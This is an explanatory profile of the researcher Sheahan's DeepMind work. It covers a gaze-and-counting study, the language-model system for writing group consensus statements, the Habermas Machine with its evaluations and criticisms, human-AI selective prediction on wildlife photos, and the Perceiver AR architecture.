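Thompson and colleagues tested whether people count less accurately when they keep their eyes still, as they should if eye movements help with counting. Among 24 volunteers, keeping the eyes still lowered accuracy by 16.6 percentage points when they had to ignore some items. Without distractions, the drop was 3.3 points and not significant. The network showed the same pattern, but only if it continued to receive changing "where" signals while its simulated gaze stayed still. The researchers interpreted these signals as covert attention, which shifts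 without an eye movement. The result therefore supports a role for attention to places more clearly than a need to move the eyes.

Sheahan contributed to the ideas and methods of the 2024 study, while Thompson and others ran the experiments and wrote the first draft. The published paper states that she was working at Google DeepMind when they submitted it in May 2024.

Thompson and colleagues wanted to explain human counting, not build the best counting software. Engineers have found other ways to count unfamiliar objects. *Industrial Object Counting from Traditional Machine Vision to Open-World Foundation Models* describes systems that count a new kind of object when given its name, and others that find repeated shapes in an image without being given a target.

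## What has she worked on at DeepMind?

At DeepMind, Sheahan worked mainly on using language models to help people reach agreement. She helped design and build the system in the 2022 consensus paper, and is credited with a smaller part in its successor, the Habermas Machine, which did better than human mediators in a 2024 study. Political theorists have questioned whether the Habermas Machine improves democracy. Sheahan also co-authored the wildlife photograph study and the Perceiver AR paper. She does not appear to have published views on AI risk or alignment in her own name.

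### Training a model to find agreement

Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to write a consensus statement, a short text meant to win the agreement of a particular group whose members hold different opinions. By contrast, developers often train language models on ratings from many people as if everyone wanted the same thing. That assumption is reasonable for summarizing an article, but not for deciding whether to raise taxes on the rich.

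The researchers began with 152 human-written questions about British politics, such as whether to renationalize the railways. They gave these as examples to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, which generated 3,500 more. They read them all and removed any that made no sense, needed specialist knowledge or seemed likely to provoke extremist views, which left 2,922.

In the UK, 3,211 people took part in 746 groups. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A version of Chinchilla then generated 16 candidate statements from the question and the group's opinions. Bakker and colleagues had fine-tuned (further trained) this version on earlier statements that participants had rated as well written. They wanted the candidates to take a range of positions, so they did not select the earlier statements for agreement.

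Next, a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate. It took in one person's opinion and one candidate at a time, and gave the pair a score. The researchers trained it on pairs of statements that the same person had rated more than one point apart on a seven-point scale, so that it learned to give the preferred statement a higher score. In the usual form of this method, the predicted chance that someone prefers statement A to statement B is

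1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ))

where *r*ᴀ and *r*ʙ are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Finally, a social welfare function combined the individual scores into one score for the group, and the system chose the candidate with the highest. Bakker and colleagues used a family of such functions:

*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

Here *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the scores of the *n* group members, and α sets how much the function penalizes inequality. When α is 0, *W* is the ordinary average. As α rises, low scores count for more, until only the lowest matters. When α is 1, the formula is undefined, so *W* is instead the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the scores).

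Suppose that the reward model predicts scores of 6, 6 and 2 for statement A, and 4.5 from all three people for statement B.

| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 4.67 | 4.5 | A |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.16 | 4.5 | B |
| Lowest score (α = ∞) | 2 | 4.5 | B |

The winner changes at an α of about 0.36, so even a mild dislike of inequality is enough to favour B. The main version of the system used the average.

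### How well the statements worked

In one experiment, people rated the system's statements alongside the opinions of the others in their group. They preferred the best statement to the best opinion 65% of the time, or 59.5% on topics that the researchers had kept out of training. But the opinions weren't written to win agreement, so comparing the statements with compromises written by people would have been a harder test.

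Bakker and colleagues also compared the full system with simpler versions on divisive rounds, about half of the total, in which group members started on different sides of the question. The table shows how often at least one statement from each version got everyone to agree at least somewhat.

| Version | Unanimous support on divisive rounds |
|---|---|
| Full system | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned model without the choice among 16 candidates | 31.9% |
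| Ordinary Chinchilla, given instructions and three examples | 31.6% |
| Ordinary Chinchilla, given instructions only | 33.8% |

Ordinary Chinchilla's statements thus won unanimous agreement in about a third of these rounds, and the extra training and selection raised that share by seven percentage points. The full system's advantage was clearer in paired comparisons, where groups preferred its statements to ordinary Chinchilla's more than 70% of the time.

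To test whether people simply liked bland statements that would suit any group, the researchers secretly left one or two opinions out of the model's input. People whose opinions were left out rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale, but rated the quality of the writing about the same. The statements therefore depended on what the group had written, though the difference was modest.

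The choice of social welfare function made no reliable difference. The researchers tested the average, the geometric mean and the lowest score, and none did best by its own standard. The only clear difference was that the average produced better results for the least satisfied person than the lowest-score rule, which was meant to protect that person. Bakker and colleagues suggested that statements with a high average also tended to please dissenters, so cases like A and B above may have been rare. In theory, operators could choose how much the system protected minorities, but the experiment did not show that this worked.

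### Sheahan's part in the consensus paper

The paper's contribution statement divides the work into eleven areas and lists Sheahan in nine. She helped to conceive the project, design the experiments, collect and analyse the data, and write the paper. She also worked on training both models, the selection by social welfare function, and the web application in which people wrote and rated. She is listed first for the software that ran the models, which had to produce statements while participants waited. She is not listed for the set of questions or the day-to-day operations.

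Michiel Bakker and Martin Chadwick, the other equal first authors, had similarly broad roles. Bakker shared the model training with Sheahan and Nat McAleese, while Chadwick worked more on the experiments and data collection. Michael Henry Tessler helped with the design and analysis and led the writing with Bakker. Summerfield contributed to most areas other than the software and model training.

### The Habermas Machine

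In their 2024 *Science* paper, Tessler and colleagues developed the system into a mediator whose proposals people could criticize. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people can reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler and Bakker were equal first authors, and Sheahan was fourth of twelve. The paper credits her with conceptualization and methodology, but not with running the experiments or writing. This suggests she helped shape the project and left most of its later stages to others.

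The new system still wrote 16 candidates and predicted each person's response, but it replaced the social welfare function with a simulated election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up without Sheahan, explains why. Averaging scores assumes that a 6 from one person means the same as a 6 from another, and it rewards exaggeration. In the example above, the third person could lower their predicted score for A from 2 to 1 by writing a more hostile opinion. A's average would fall to 4.33, and B would win. In a ranked vote, A would still win by two to one, but the vote would ignore how strongly the third person objects.

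The election uses the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by how many people rank one above the other. A statement that beats all the others wins, and the method has a rule for cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Near-identical statements do not split the vote. After ranking the first statements, people wrote criticisms of the winner, and the machine produced revised versions for a second vote. Each question took about 15 minutes.

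This study tested the machine against a harder opponent than the 2022 study did. In each of 75 groups, Tessler and colleagues picked one member at random to be the mediator, trained them and offered them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine can beat an experienced mediator.

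Participants' criticisms improved the statements. People preferred the revised version to the first in 64% to 68% of cases. This might have been only because they had put more effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the criticisms. People ranked the revisions that used the criticisms higher.

Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The gap grew by about eight points on average after people used the machine, and did not change when they only read each other's opinions. But groups also converged when the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything specific to AI.

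The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, matching their share of the group, and the revised statements gave them 36%. But people's own views shifted more often towards the majority. Of the rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues named the narrow range of participants as a limitation. The 2024 study therefore added a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The assembly reached levels of agreement similar to those in the other groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. All the participants were still in the UK, so it is unknown how well the results apply elsewhere.

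Two other limits from 2022 remain. The groups still had no more than five members, because the early model could read only a handful of opinions. Newer models can read thousands, but the 2026 paper warned that a statement meant to please a huge group might be short and bland, and that no person could easily check it. One proposed solution is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find a statement for each table, and then keep combining the tables ten at a time. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, but Tessler and colleagues have not tested the method.

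The other limit is factual accuracy. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not inform participants and relies on them already knowing the subject. If everyone in a group believes something false, the machine's statement may include it. Tessler and colleagues suggested adding expert testimony or an AI assistant that can find evidence, though either could steer people towards a conclusion.

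### What critics object to

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a scholar named Volpe argued that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not make consensus the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this objection in 2024, when they wrote that a group statement can describe disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing all its views. This is a reasonable defence of some statements, but the system still selects for predicted agreement, which doesn't directly reward preserving a useful dispute.

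Others object to the role the machine gives people. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argued that it relegates humans to a secondary role in deliberation. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) criticized the tendency to treat democratic problems as technical ones. In the machine's standard procedure, participants never speak to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the study, argued that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

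Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may give people fewer chances to build trust and empathy, but point out that it lets them speak without worrying what others will think. In surveys, participants usually felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Those answers address the fear of manipulation better than the concern about relationships. Addressing that concern would require a comparison with groups that talk face to face.

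Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different problem in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Research's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, without understanding its designers' choices about ranking and training. The concern is plausible because participants knew an algorithm had written the group statements. Researchers could test it by showing people the same statement and telling half of them that a person wrote it.

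In *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, a response on the *Science* website, Spang and Coeckelbergh focused on equal votes among people with unequal stakes. A rent cap, for example, matters more to a tenant facing eviction than to a homeowner. According to the 2026 paper, designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight, but people with a lot at stake are not always in the minority.

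Other researchers have since tried different designs. *Beyond Moderation* tested AI-written consensus statements between rounds of online discussion, so participants also talked to each other. They preferred the resulting conversations, and the effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views. The Habermas Machine still requires participants to read, write and come back, so *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This saves time but seems even more open to Palomo Hernández's objection.

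In January 2026, Tessler and colleagues still described real political decisions as possible uses. They did not know whether people would take part honestly when the result mattered, or whether some would learn to manipulate it.

### Her other DeepMind papers

Before the consensus paper, Sheahan worked on selective prediction, in which an AI system decides easy cases and leaves hard ones to a person. She was third of eight authors on the study by Bondi and colleagues, but her exact part in it is unclear. The task was to tell whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI gave each photograph a score from 0 to 1 and passed it to a person if the score fell within a band where the AI was less reliable.

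Designers of such systems had usually assumed that people judge a photograph the same way whether or not they know about the AI. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 people and 80 difficult photographs. People were right 58.4% of the time with no information from the AI. Their accuracy rose to 61.9% when they learned only that the AI had passed the photograph on, perhaps because they looked more carefully.

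Showing people the AI's guess made them less accurate overall. When they saw only the guess, their accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the AI had judged correctly and fell by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI when it was right, so a correct guess had less room to help. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half, and they did not expect the same pattern in every task. Still, the result shows that designers need to test the person and the AI together.

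Sheahan was eleventh of fifteen authors on the Perceiver AR paper by Hawthorne and colleagues, and her part in it is also unclear. A standard transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, compares every item in its input with every earlier one in every layer, so doubling the input roughly quadruples this work. Perceiver AR reduces this work by first condensing the input into a much smaller set of internal items and doing the later processing on those.

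If the input has *M* items, the smaller set has *N* and the network has *L* layers, the computation grows with *MN* + *LN*² instead of *LM*². With 65,536 inputs, 1,024 internal items and six layers, this reduces the computation by a factor of about 350. In one test, the network reproduced the first half of sequences of 131,072 items without an error. It also matched or beat the best earlier results on standard tests of predicting images and books.

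Sheahan has no confirmed credit on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. DBLP's list of her papers, last updated in June 2025, includes none of the Gemini technical reports. She may still have contributed, since those reports name a very large number of people and a bibliography can miss some of them.

### Her public views on AI

Sheahan has come closest to taking a public position on AI risk in the jointly written 2022 paper. Bakker and colleagues warned that people could use language models for political manipulation, that a consensus statement could contain false information, and that someone could present it as unanimous when it was not. They also thought confident writers might gain too much influence. Sheahan was one of five people credited with writing the paper, but the contribution statement does not say who wrote these warnings, and all eleven authors put their names to them.
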